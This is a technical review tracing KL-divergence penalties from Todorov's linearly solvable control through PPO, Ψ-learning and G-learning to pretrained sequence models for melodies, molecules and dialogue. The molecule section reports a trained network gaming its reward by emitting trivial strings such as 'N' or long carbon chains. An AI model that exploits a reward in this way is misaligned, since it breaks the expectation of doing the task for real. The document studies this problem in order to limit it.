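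### Combining solutions

Linear equations have the useful property that their solutions add. Suppose that several problems have the same passive dynamics, state costs and terminal states, and differ only in their final costs g₁, g₂ and so on. If the final cost g of a new problem satisfies

exp(−g(x)) = Σ wₖ exp(−gₖ(x))

at every terminal state, then z = Σ wₖ zₖ everywhere, and the new problem needs no further solving. As Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, shows, the new optimal transitions are a mixture of the old ones, and the weight of component k in state x is proportional to wₖzₖ(x). Each component therefore matters most where its own target is cheap to reach. With equal weights, g is close to the smallest of the gₖ, so the new task is roughly to reach whichever target is cheapest.

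Todorov applied this to a model of a human arm with two joints. He divided the joint angles and velocities into a grid and added a variable to detect when the hand had come to rest, which gave about 20 million states. Each state had only about 50 possible next states, and the solver converged in about 30 iterations and less than two minutes. Mixing the controllers for two distant targets produced a controller that moved the hand to either target, depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something disturbed the movement.

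Later work uses the same property to transfer solutions to new tasks. In *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), a system that has solved a fixed set of basic tasks can reach for a rectangle without training on that task. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, store a matrix with a row for each nonterminal state and a column for each terminal state. Multiplying it by the exponentiated final rewards gives the optimal values for any choice of those rewards. The matrix depends on the passive dynamics and the other rewards, so changing either requires recomputing it.

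### Disturbances the controller cannot influence

Todorov did not consider the KL form of the cost much of a restriction. A more serious restriction was that controls and noise must be able to cause the same transitions. Dvijotham and Todorov explain that the controller cannot make moves that could never happen by chance, and that anything that can happen by chance must also be open to control, but much real randomness cannot be controlled.

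For example, suppose that the wind determines whether the next state has a cost-to-go of 0 or 10, with equal probability. If the controller cannot affect the wind, the expected future cost is 5. The linear equation instead gives −log(0.5 + 0.5 exp(−10)) = 0.69, because it allows the controller to guarantee good wind for a KL penalty of log 2. Bušić and Meyn make the same objection to one of Todorov's own examples, a car that has to park on top of a hill. If wind and rain affect the car, the formula for the optimal transitions would require the driver to change the weather.

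The problem disappears when actions have deterministic results, since choosing a distribution over next states is then the same as choosing a distribution over actions. Esterhuysen and Jonsson state the requirement more generally by assuming that, for every reweighting of the passive transitions, some policy can produce it. They note that deterministic MDPs, which include ordinary token generation, satisfy this assumption. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses Todorov's equations to model planning in the brain. It first solves tasks with random transitions as if they were controllable. This worked well enough on a two-step task from experiments on human and animal planning, but Piray and Daw also constructed tasks on which it fails.

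Bušić and Meyn solve the constrained problem. They split the state into a part that the controller influences, such as a drone's position, and a part determined by nature, such as the wind. The controller chooses probabilities only for the first part. The probabilities for the second part are the same with and without control, so they cancel in the log ratio and add nothing to the KL cost. The optimal choice is still an exponential reweighting of the passive dynamics, but the exponent now contains the cost-to-go averaged over the possible next states of nature. In the wind example this average is 5, the correct value. The equation for z is no longer linear, because the average is taken over v before exponentiating rather than over z.

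Bušić and Meyn replace the linear equation with a differential equation. They multiply the state reward by a weight ζ. At ζ = 0 the state reward vanishes, so the solution is the passive dynamics. The differential equation describes how the solution changes as ζ increases, and following it gives the optimal policy for every weight along the way. In their test, a drone crossed a 15-by-15 grid in wind that switched among five patterns, which makes 1,125 states. A laptop computed all the policies in less than an hour. Far from the target the drone used little control, probably because it was better to wait for the wind to change.

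### The link between noise and cost

Todorov also acknowledged that, as in path-integral control, steering has a high cost where there is little noise. Forcing a transition with a passive probability of 0.5 has a KL cost of 0.69, while forcing one with a passive probability of 0.001 has a KL cost of 6.9, regardless of the real effort involved. Todorov suggested raising the state costs until they outweigh the KL costs, provided that exp(−q) does not become too small for the computer to represent.

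Multiplying all state and final costs by a constant gives the same policy as dividing the penalty coefficient by that constant. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes this coefficient explicitly as λ, so the desirability function is exp(−v/λ). As λ approaches zero, the problem becomes the original one without a KL cost. Piray and Daw tested the approximation on a decision tree with seven levels, two branches at each node and random costs between 0 and 10, and the average cost was close to the minimum. They explain that λ cannot be lowered indefinitely because the calculation multiplies very small numbers by very large ones and eventually runs out of precision.

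### Rényi divergences and attitudes to risk

Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, replaced the KL divergence with a larger family, the Rényi divergences, which have a parameter α. They also changed the objective so that it takes account of how much the total cost varies as well as its average. A positive α penalizes variation and makes the controller risk-averse, and a negative α makes it risk-seeking. The equation remains linear for every α other than 1 if the desirability function becomes z(x) = exp(−(1 − α)v(x)):

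z(x) = exp(−(1 − α)q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

Setting α to 0 gives the KL case, and at α = 1 the equation is linear in v itself. The optimal transitions are proportional to p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)) for every α.

Dvijotham and Todorov show that, when α is positive, the risk-averse controller also plays the best strategy in a game against an adversary who alters the transitions to raise the controller's cost and incurs a KL cost for doing so. A larger α makes the adversary stronger relative to the controller, so the controller must be more cautious. The extension does not solve the wind problem, because the controller still chooses among distributions over whole next states.

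In the test, a point mass moved over two hills under random disturbances, and its cost was lower at greater heights. One hill was slightly taller but steep, so a small push could send the mass down into the high-cost valley. The other was broader and safer. With α = 0.1 the controller kept the mass on the broader hill, with α = −0.1 it tended to keep it on the taller one, and with α = 0 the mass spent about equal time on each.

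## From physical dynamics to priors and previous policies

In Todorov's routing and maintenance tests, the modeler already chose the passive dynamics instead of measuring them. Other researchers treated the reference as a prior belief, a default habit, or the learner's policy before its latest update, all of which have little to do with uncontrolled motion.

### Control as inference

The reading as a prior belief comes from estimation theory. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves at random through states that nobody observes directly, and each state makes some measurements more likely than others. Let r(x, t) be the probability of all measurements from time t onward if the state at time t is x. It satisfies

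r(x, t) = p(yₜ|x) Σ p(x′|x) r(x′, t + 1)

where yₜ is the measurement at time t. The linear Bellman equation, z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′), has the same form. As Todorov showed in *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), the two problems have the same solution, up to a constant factor, if the state cost q is minus the log of the measurement's probability. A state with a cost of 2 then corresponds to one in which the actual measurement had a probability of exp(−2), or 0.135.

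In the earlier system with a start and a goal, each step at the start costs 1 and the passive dynamics reach the goal half the time. Suppose we replace the cost with an alarm that stays silent with probability exp(−1) at each step spent at the start and never sounds at the goal. The probability that a run from the start is silent throughout is 0.225, which is the desirability of the start. The probability that a run reaches the goal on its first step is 0.5, but if we learn that the run was silent, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.225) = 0.816, which is the optimal transition probability. The passive dynamics are the prior, the exponentiated negative costs are the likelihood, and the optimally controlled system follows the posterior.

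Kalman had described a duality between control and estimation half a century earlier, for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, but it proved hard to extend. Todorov attributed the difficulty to Kalman's pairing of the curvature of the cost-to-go with the covariance of the state estimate. The exponential relation between costs and probabilities instead pairs the curvature with the inverse of the covariance, and with that change the duality extends to nonlinear systems. It covers only control problems with a KL cost, though, because an estimation problem contains no actions to choose.

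In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) wrote the whole expected cost of a control problem as a KL divergence over trajectories. This let them use standard approximate inference methods instead of the Bellman equation. In one test, a planner had to rebuild a tower of blocks at another place on a ring. The reference picked a location at random and moved its top block left, right or not at all. It described the permitted moves rather than the physics of an uncontrolled system, since blocks stay where they are if nobody touches them. Exact inference needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for four blocks and six locations. Belief propagation, a common approximation, worked only on small instances, while a more elaborate approximation found a correct plan in every run but took more computing time.

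The inference view needs care when the dynamics are random. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial, gives each step a binary variable that marks it as optimal with probability exp(reward), then infers which actions are likely given that every step was optimal. With deterministic dynamics, exact inference solves the control problem. With random dynamics, the posterior gives lucky outcomes too much probability, as the linear Bellman equation does with the wind. In that case the tutorial uses variational inference, which searches for the closest match to the posterior within a restricted set of distributions, here those that keep the dynamics unchanged.

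Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, raised a related objection to Kappen and colleagues. Suppose a controller pushes a system once, noise with a variance of 1 then disturbs it, and the final cost is ½x². The posterior over final states has a variance of ½. A push can shift the outcomes but cannot reduce their variance, so no controller produces this posterior. The difficulty goes away in continuous time, because over a very short step the optimal distribution is a shifted copy of the passive one.

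### The cost of changing one's mind

Decision theory usually describes a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility, ignoring the effort of finding the best action. An agent with bounded rationality has limited resources and must weigh the quality of a choice against the effort of reaching it. In *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, Braun, Ortega and colleagues measure this effort by the KL divergence of the agent's final choice probabilities from the default probabilities it started with. The agent maximizes expected utility minus α times the divergence, so α is the penalty coefficient and the default is the reference. An agent with no initial preferences has a uniform default.

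Braun and colleagues argue for this measure partly from physics. A gas particle that may be anywhere in a box can represent a uniform distribution. Ruling out half the possibilities corresponds to compressing the gas to half its volume, which takes work proportional to log 2. Ruling out all but a fraction p takes work proportional to −log p. They also derive the logarithm from axioms, which require that utilities add up when events combine and that more probable choices have higher utility.

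In one of their examples, a system starts at x₀, the agent adds a control u to it, and the utility of the result is −½k(x₀ + u)². By default, u is random with mean 0 and variance σ². The optimal mean control is

−x₀ / (1 + α/(kσ²))

If α equals kσ², the agent corrects half of the error on average. As α falls to zero, the agent approaches perfect rationality, where it corrects the whole error and its control is no longer random.

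The KL divergence measures how much a distribution changes, but not the work needed to find out what to change it to. To be certain of opening a safe with a million possible combinations on the first attempt, a person's choice must diverge from uniform guessing by 13.8 nats, whether they remember the combination or spent a week working it out. Similarly, a language model does not compute more per token when its probabilities are further from those of its reference. The bounded-rationality reading gives a reason to choose a KL penalty for an agent that needs resources to process information, but the penalty does not measure computing effort.

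### Staying close to the last policy

A separate line of work addressed the more practical problem that a learner estimates the value of actions from data collected under an earlier policy, and these estimates become less reliable as the new policy moves away from that data. The natural reference is then the policy that produced the data, which changes after every update.

This work began with the question of how to measure a small step. An ordinary policy-gradient step follows the direction that raises expected reward fastest for its length. In *A Natural Policy Gradient*, Kakade (2002) objected that this direction depends on the units of the policy's parameters. Equal changes in a parameter can also change the policy by very different amounts. If a coin's parameter is its chance of heads, moving from 0.50 to 0.51 produces a divergence of 0.0002 nats from the old coin, while moving from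 0.01 to 0.02 produces 0.0039, about twenty times as much. Kakade measured steps with the Fisher information matrix, which reflects changes in the action probabilities.

The natural gradient was meant to avoid long plateaus in learning. In a problem with two states, the ordinary gradient made the learner settle in the worse state, and its chance of being in the better one fell from one in five to one in ten million. The natural gradient reached the optimal policy about ten million times sooner. In the game Tetris, an existing method that jumped to the apparently best policy at each update improved quickly and then got drastically worse, for reasons Kakade could not explain. The natural gradient improved somewhat more slowly but did not get worse.

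Kakade's paper does not mention KL divergence. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, credit Bagnell and Schneider with showing in 2003 that Kakade's constraint approximates a limit on the divergence between the trajectories of the old and new policies. The approximation holds only for small steps. Relative entropy policy search (REPS) imposes the limit directly. Let q(s, a) be the share of the data in which the learner was in state s and took action a, and let μ(s) be the share of time that the new policy π would spend in s. REPS maximizes expected reward subject to

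Σ μ(s) π(a|s) log [ μ(s) π(a|s) / q(s, a) ] ≤ ε

The sum runs over states as well as actions, so the limit also applies to changes in where the learner spends its time. The solution is

π(a|s) = q(s, a) exp(δ(s, a)/η) / Σ q(s, b) exp(δ(s, b)/η)

where the sum runs over the actions b. The quantity δ(s, a), the Bellman error, is the reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. If the data came from the last policy, this is an exponential reweighting of that policy, with η as the penalty coefficient. The user chooses only ε. The method finds η and the state values together by minimizing a convex function, so the price of a nat follows from the size of the allowed step.

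Peters and colleagues wanted to prevent premature convergence and optimization bias. In premature convergence, a learner switches to the best action seen so far, stops exploring, and may never find a better one. In optimization bias, a learner abandons a state because it has tried only bad actions there. REPS learned faster than two policy-gradient methods on three small problems. Its limit on each step reduced the risk of premature convergence but did not remove it. In simulated table tennis, where REPS chose among ready-made strokes, it could start from a success rate of about 24% and converge prematurely at about 39%, while better starting policies led to rates of up to 59%.

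*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which cites the work of Kakade and of Bagnell and Schneider, as well as REPS, brought the idea to neural networks. A trust region is the neighborhood of the current policy where the learner's estimates are treated as reliable. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Schulman and colleagues started from a procedure that in theory improves the policy at every update, then made approximations to get a practical algorithm, TRPO. TRPO maximizes an estimate of the improvement, based on samples from the old policy, while limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Because of the approximations, the theoretical guarantee does not fully apply to TRPO.

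The next method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), replaces the constraint with something simpler. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes two versions. One subtracts β KL(π_old, π) from the estimated improvement. After each update, it halves β if the measured divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. The old policy comes first in this divergence, so the average is over actions the learner has already sampled.

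The other version, clipping, uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Suppose the clip range is 0.2. If an action turned out better than the policy's average in that state, raising its probability increases the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. If the action turned out worse, lowering its probability increases the objective only until the ratio reaches 0.8. Clipping did better than the KL penalty in the original experiments. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) calls it a heuristic constraint that makes training more stable by preventing very large updates.

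Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that PPO's clipped objective has exactly the same gradient as a KL-penalized objective whose coefficient varies from sample to sample and jumps at the edge of the clip range. The two objectives gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks.

### Ψ-learning and G-learning

Two other methods add a KL penalty to the learning of action values, each with a different reference. Jaques and colleagues later adapted both to sequence models.

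Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, use the previous policy as the prior, compute the best policy under the resulting KL objective, and make that the next prior. Their learning rule, Ψ-learning, stores a number Ψ(x, u) for each state x and control u. After a step from x to y with reward R, it makes the update

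Ψ(x, u) ← Ψ(x, u) + α [ R + γΨ̄(y) − Ψ̄(x) ]

where α is now a learning rate, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Ψ̄(x) is the log of the sum of exp(Ψ) over the controls in x. The policy chooses u with probability exp(Ψ(x, u) − Ψ̄(x)). For the best controls, Ψ settles at the optimal value. For all others it falls without limit, so their probabilities go to zero.

Rawlik and colleagues wanted to solve ordinary control problems without the link between noise and cost that path-integral control requires. They prove that, with exact updates over a fixed number of time steps, expected cost never rises from one policy to the next and approaches the minimum of the original, unpenalized problem. The initial policy only has to give every control some probability, but it affects how long learning takes. The average excess cost over N updates is at most the divergence of the best policy's trajectories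 from the initial policy's, divided by N times a constant that scales the costs. For example, with 20 successive choices between two controls, a uniform initial policy and a constant of 1, the divergence is at most 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats, so the average excess over 100 updates is at most about 0.14.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) addresses a different problem, the bias that noise causes in Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the cost-to-go of a state by taking the lowest of its estimates for the actions there. When the estimates are noisy, the lowest tends to be too low by chance. If two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently 0 or 2 with equal probability, the lower of the two estimates averages 0.5. In terms of rewards, Q-learning overestimates the value of its actions.

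Their method, G-learning, penalizes divergence from a fixed prior policy ρ, which is uniform in their experiments. After an immediate cost c and a move to state s′, it adjusts its estimate G toward

c − γβ log Σ ρ(a′|s′) exp(−G(s′, a′)/β)

The log term replaces the minimum with a softer one. In the example, with β = 1, it turns the two noisy estimates into a figure that averages 0.78 instead of 0.5. A very large β gives the plain average of the estimates, which is correct here but too pessimistic when some actions really are worse. Fox and colleagues therefore start with a large coefficient and reduce it in proportion to 1/t, so that the method gradually turns into Q-learning as the estimates improve. (Their own β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient, and it grows.)

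On an eight-by-eight grid with noisy costs, G-learning had less bias and found better policies than Q-learning, Ψ-learning and several other methods. Fox and colleagues tuned its schedule for each problem in five preliminary runs, extra runs that the other methods did not need. They attribute G-learning's advantage over Ψ-learning to the penalties that Ψ-learning accumulates on actions it estimates to be bad. If early noise leads to a mistaken penalty, the learner has to undo it later. However, a fixed prior can slow learning if it gives low probability to good actions.

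### A fixed reference and a moving one

A constant-coefficient penalty on divergence from a fixed reference changes which policy is optimal. However long training lasts, the best policy is a compromise between reward and closeness to the reference. A penalty on divergence from the previous policy instead affects the path training takes. It makes each update smaller, but the next update starts from wherever the last one ended.

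Suppose a policy chooses between response A, with reward 1, and response B, with reward 0, and initially gives A a probability of 0.01. With β = 5, the optimal update multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/5), or about 1.22. Repeating the optimization changes nothing further if the initial policy remains the reference, but it multiplies the odds by the same factor each time if each new policy becomes the next reference.

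| Updates | Probability of A, fixed reference | Probability of A, moving reference | Divergence of the moving-reference policy from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.355 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.012 | 0.803 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 0.012 | 0.996 | 4.56 |

With the moving reference, each updated policy diverges from the previous one by at most 0.005 nats, and the fifty divergences add up to only about 0.1, but the final policy is 4.56 nats from the initial one. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so dividing a long move into many short ones makes the sum much smaller than the divergence between the endpoints.

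In this example, n updates with a moving reference and coefficient β give the same policy as a single optimization with the fixed reference and coefficient β/n. Fifty updates at β = 5 are therefore equivalent to one optimization with the fixed reference and β = 0.1. As training continues, the initial policy constrains the result less. G-learning produces the same effect by design, by keeping the reference fixed and shrinking the coefficient. If the reward for A were a mistake, a constant penalty against the initial policy would keep A rare, but small steps with a moving reference would only delay the point at which the policy chooses A most of the time.

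Developers use both kinds of limit at once when they train a language model with PPO and a KL penalty. Clipping compares the model with its version before the latest round of updates, and the penalty compares it with a fixed reference model.

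## Pretrained sequence models as the reference: melodies, molecules and dialogue

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) say that *Sequence Tutor* was the first work to use KL control with a frozen copy of a pretrained network as the reference. Earlier references, such as a random walk or a uniform prior, contained little knowledge. A network trained on thousands of songs can already write rough melodies, so reinforcement learning only has to correct their faults.

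### The frozen network

Jaques and colleagues used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which generate a sequence one token at a time and carry a memory of the earlier tokens. By training to predict the next token, such a network learns local patterns but not much overall structure. One text network from 2013 spelled words correctly and got most of the grammar right, but changed topic several times in a paragraph. *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a Magenta blog post that Jaques wrote as an intern on this Google Brain project, describes similar faults in melodies, which wandered and often got stuck on one note.

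Other researchers had already tried to fix such faults by pretraining a translation or dialogue network on data and then using reinforcement learning to train it further on a reward, such as a standard score for translation quality. Pretraining provided a workable starting point, since reinforcement learning from scratch often fails to converge, but nothing kept the network near that point afterwards. This does no harm if the reward covers everything that matters, but for melodies Jaques and colleagues had only some rules based on a textbook.

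Their method loads the pretrained weights into three networks. One learns the value of each possible next token, a second is a slowly updated copy that steadies the learning, and the third, the Reward RNN, never changes. The Reward RNN gives the probability p(a|s) of token a after the sequence s, and it serves as the reference policy. The objective is

E[r]/c − KL(π, p)

where r is the total reward for the sequence. Multiplying by c gives the familiar E[r] − c KL(π, p), so c is the penalty coefficient. Jaques and colleagues describe this as a KL control problem and cite Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik for it.

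They had several reasons for the penalty, including improving the sequences "while maintaining information originally learned from data" and keeping them varied. The penalty rewards the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices widely, so it discourages a network from producing the same few sequences repeatedly.

They also distrusted the reward, because "often the hand-crafted rewards cannot be fully trusted". They did not fully trust the data either, since it can contain biases, and they wanted a method that treated neither "as a perfect metric of task success". Their distrust of the reward comes closest to the later safety argument for the penalty, which is that the reward is a flawed stand-in for what people want. In 2017, though, a flawed reward was likely to produce only a dull melody or a useless molecule.

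### Three learning rules

The link to control theory came second. According to the Magenta post, the first version of the method simply added the log probability from the frozen network to the reward. With ordinary Q-learning, the value of token a then moves toward

log p(a|s) + r/c + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is now the reward for this token, s′ is the sequence with a added, and γ is again the discount. Jaques and colleagues then noticed that this was nearly the objective of KL control, except that it lacked the entropy term, −log π. They derived two further versions that include it.

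Without the entropy term, the best policy always picks the same token. Suppose the frozen network gives note A a probability of 0.8 and note B 0.2, B earns a reward of 1 for following a rule, and c is 0.5. The log-prior method scores A at log 0.8 = −0.22 and B at log 0.2 + 2 = 0.39, so its best policy always plays B. Under the full KL objective, the odds of B are 0.2 exp(2) to 0.8, so the best policy plays B 65% of the time.

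In practice, the two methods were closer than this suggests. Jaques and colleagues did not want a deterministic composer, so after training with the log-prior method, they sampled notes with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). For a single choice, this gives the same 65% as the KL penalty.

A real difference remains in how the methods value the future. The Ψ-learning version replaces the maximum with a sum:

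log p(a|s) + r/c + γ log Σ exp(Ψ(s′, a′))

Suppose that, after a certain note, the frozen network assigns probability 0.1 to each of ten continuations, and none of them earns any reward. The maximum log probability is log 0.1, or −2.3, while the log of the summed probabilities is 0. The log-prior method therefore gives a note a lower value just because many different notes could plausibly follow it. Ψ-learning does not, which fits the aim of keeping the melodies varied.

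The third version, G-learning, stores only what the rewards add to the frozen network's log probability. Substituting Ψ = log p + G into the Ψ-learning rule gives the target

r/c + γ log Σ p(a′|s′) exp(G(s′, a′))

and the policy chooses a with probability proportional to p(a|s) exp(G(s, a)). Both methods thus get the same kind of prior, whereas Rawlik and colleagues had used the previous policy in Ψ-learning and Fox and colleagues a uniform one in G-learning. Because one rule is only a rewriting of the other, exact learning would lead both to the same policy. Any difference between their results must come from the way the networks learn.

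### Melodies

For the first experiment, Jaques and colleagues extracted single-voice melodies from 30,000 songs and trained a small network on them. On held-out melodies, it predicted the next token correctly 92% of the time, which is less impressive if much of a melody consists of held notes and repeats. In the melodies the network generated, 63.3% of the notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch.

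The rules rewarded melodies for staying in key, starting on the tonic (the key's main note), moving back in the opposite direction after a large leap, and reaching their highest and lowest notes only once each. They also rewarded motifs, defined as bars with at least three different notes, and penalized a melody for resembling a copy of itself shifted by one to three beats. A note could sound at most four times in a row unless the network held it or inserted a rest. Jaques and colleagues did not think these rules were complete or even necessary for good music.

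They then generated 100,000 melodies with each model:

| Share of notes, leaps or melodies | Pretrained network | Log-prior Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes excessively repeated | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
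| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

Excessive repetition almost disappeared because each offending note incurred a penalty of 100. With c = 0.5, this amounts to 200 nats, far more than any likely gap between notes in the frozen network's log-probabilities. The reward for a unique highest or lowest note was only 3, given at the end of the melody, and Jaques and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on this measure to the reward's small size. The discount probably weakened it further. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 3 at the end is worth only 0.003 ten notes earlier, when the network might repeat the high note.

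G-learning did worse than the pretrained network on several rules. It played 28.7% of its notes out of key and never started on the tonic. It also stayed closest to the data, as measured by the probability the frozen network gave its melodies. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the G-learning policy kept some of the frozen network's strong tendency to repeat notes because it multiplies its own output by that network's probabilities. The starting weights may explain part of this. A Ψ-network initialized with the pretrained weights starts with the pretrained policy, but a G-network with the same weights has its output multiplied by the frozen network's probabilities again, so odds of 4 to 1 under the frozen network become 16 to 1.

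Jaques and colleagues trained another model on the music rules alone to see what the frozen network contributed. It began with the same pretrained weights, but the average log probability of its notes under the frozen network fell to −3.65. This is about the log probability each note would have if all 38 options were equally likely. The other three models stayed above this level through three million training steps. Starting from pretrained weights was evidently not enough to preserve what the network had learned.

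Jaques and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the rules-only model as essentially random by the frozen network's standards. Notes picked uniformly at random would average a log probability of −3.64 only if the frozen network assigned equal probability to all 38 options. If the probabilities are unequal, random notes average lower, because the logarithm drops steeply for very unlikely notes. The rules-only model had lost a great deal, but it probably still did better than chance.

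Listeners on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then compared pairs of melodies. Across 192 ratings, they preferred the melodies from all three of Jaques and colleagues' models to those from the pretrained network (p < 0.001). They also preferred log-prior Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning, with no significant difference between the first two. So the music rules helped, but the study provides little evidence about the KL penalty itself, because listeners never heard the rules-only model. The ratings also give no reason to prefer the full KL objective over the simpler log-prior reward.

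The choice of c also depended on how the melodies sounded. Raising c kept them more probable under the frozen network, but Jaques and colleagues settled on 0.5 because they thought the melodies sounded better at that value. This was a matter of taste, whereas path-integral control had tied the coefficient to the noise and the penalty on control effort.

### Molecules and an exploited reward

The second experiment used the same approach to design drug-like molecules. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES. Amphetamine, for example, is CC(N)Cc1ccccc1. A network can learn to produce these strings the same way it learns to produce melodies, but many of the strings it produces break the rules of the notation or describe impossible molecules. Only 30.3% of the pretrained network's strings were valid.

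The reward combined validity with three properties a program can calculate: ease of synthesis, a general drug-likeness score from 0 to 1, and logP, which measures how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water. It also penalized unrealistically large rings of carbon atoms, as earlier work had done.

The network learned to earn this reward without designing useful molecules. It could repeatedly output N, a valid one-letter string for ammonia, or output a long chain of carbon atoms (CCCCC and so on), which has an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues responded by writing two more penalties by hand, one for strings shorter than any in the training data and another for runs of carbon longer than any in that data. It is unclear whether they were already using the KL penalty when they first saw these strings.

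The final run used Ψ-learning, the two extra penalties and c = 2.85. The share of valid strings rose, but only to 35.8%. Average logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21, and the molecules became easier to synthesize. But drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though the reward included it. The trained network favored simple molecules with a lot of carbon, which are more likely to be valid and tend to have a high logP and be easy to make.

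Jaques and colleagues add that carbon was also very common under the pretrained network, and a KL penalty only discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference. If the frozen network gives another carbon atom a probability of 0.5, adding one raises the divergence by at most 0.69 nats, which a modest reward can outweigh. A very short string such as N can also incur little penalty, because only one token before the end of the string adds to the divergence. The extra penalties discouraged strings that the KL penalty had not discouraged, or could not have been relied on to discourage.

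Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised the same problem. They worked at the drug company AstraZeneca, and they objected that the method of Jaques and colleagues needed hand-written rules and could still exploit the reward with molecules that were too simple. Their own method, REINVENT, keeps a frozen network, the Prior, trained on 1.5 million molecules, and trains a copy of it, the Agent. For each complete string y, they define a target

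log P_prior(y) + σS(y)

where the score S runs from −1 to 1 and σ sets its weight. The Agent generates a batch of strings, and training reduces the squared difference between this target and the Agent's own log probability of each string.

Olivecrona and colleagues present the squared difference as a new cost function, but it leads back to the same objective. Exponentiating the target gives P_prior exp(σS), the exponential reweighting of the Prior before normalization, with 1/σ as the penalty coefficient. For one string, the gradient of the squared difference is

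−2 (log P_prior + σS − log P_agent) ∇log P_agent

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the Agent's weights. Averaged over strings that the Agent generates, this equals −2 times the gradient of

σE[S] − KL(P_agent, P_prior)

Reducing the squared difference on the Agent's own strings therefore raises the KL-penalized objective. The paper also considers an alternative, an ordinary policy-gradient method with log P_prior + σS as its reward. This method lacks the −log P_agent term, as does the log-prior version of Sequence Tutor.

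When the score came from a model that predicts whether a molecule acts on a dopamine receptor, the model classified more than 95% of the Agent's molecules as active. This mostly shows that the Agent learned to score well on that model. The Agent also generated molecules that experiments had already confirmed as active, though neither the Prior nor the predictive model had seen them, which is a stronger result. Chemists still use the approach. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) works with REINVENT4, which also adds the score to the Prior's log-likelihood to keep molecules chemically plausible.

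### The first dialogue agents

Sequence Tutor contains no dialogue experiment, although Lambert cites it for the claim that the KL penalty was first applied to dialogue agents. It mentions dialogue only when discussing other people's work, including the tendency of dialogue networks to repeat themselves. Jaques's group turned to dialogue two years later in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, which appeared at the end of June 2019, a few months before Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the fuller account, and Lambert cites it for the next step, the spread of KL control as a way to fine-tune pretrained models.

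Jaques and colleagues wanted chatbots to learn from real conversations. Letting a chatbot learn while it talks to the public is risky because people may teach it to be offensive. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot for this sort of behavior within a day of its release. Jaques and colleagues therefore collected conversations first, removed profanities, and trained new chatbots on the fixed collection, so they could test each one before anyone else talked to it. Researchers call training on a fixed collection offline or batch reinforcement learning.

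Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected 45,179 usable pairs of user input and response. Users could vote responses up or down but seldom did, so the researchers calculated rewards from the text, keeping those that tended to be higher for upvoted responses. Some of these rewards depended on the user's reaction, such as laughter ("ha" or "lol") or positive sentiment. Others depended on the chatbot's response, which earned 0.5 for a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark.

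### Extrapolation error

Q-learning can in principle learn from conversations that another model produced, but a fixed collection contains only a tiny fraction of possible responses. The network also estimates values for responses outside the collection, and no data correct those estimates. If an estimate is too high, the trained policy will favor that response. Jaques and colleagues call this extrapolation error. The error spreads because the estimate for each token depends on the estimates for the tokens after it.

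An ordinary learner would try the overvalued response, see a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try it. Having more options also worsens the overestimation that Fox and colleagues had tried to reduce in Q-learning. Suppose the true value of every option is 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 1.4 for the 8 actions of a typical video game and about 4 for the 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary of these chatbots.

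The KL penalty limits this in two ways. First, it changes how the values are estimated. In the same example, Ψ-learning and G-learning replace the maximum with log Σ p exp(G), where the G values contain the errors. The average of this quantity lies between 0 and 0.5, whatever probabilities p the frozen network assigns. A token that the frozen network considers very unlikely can add little to the sum even if its value is greatly overestimated.

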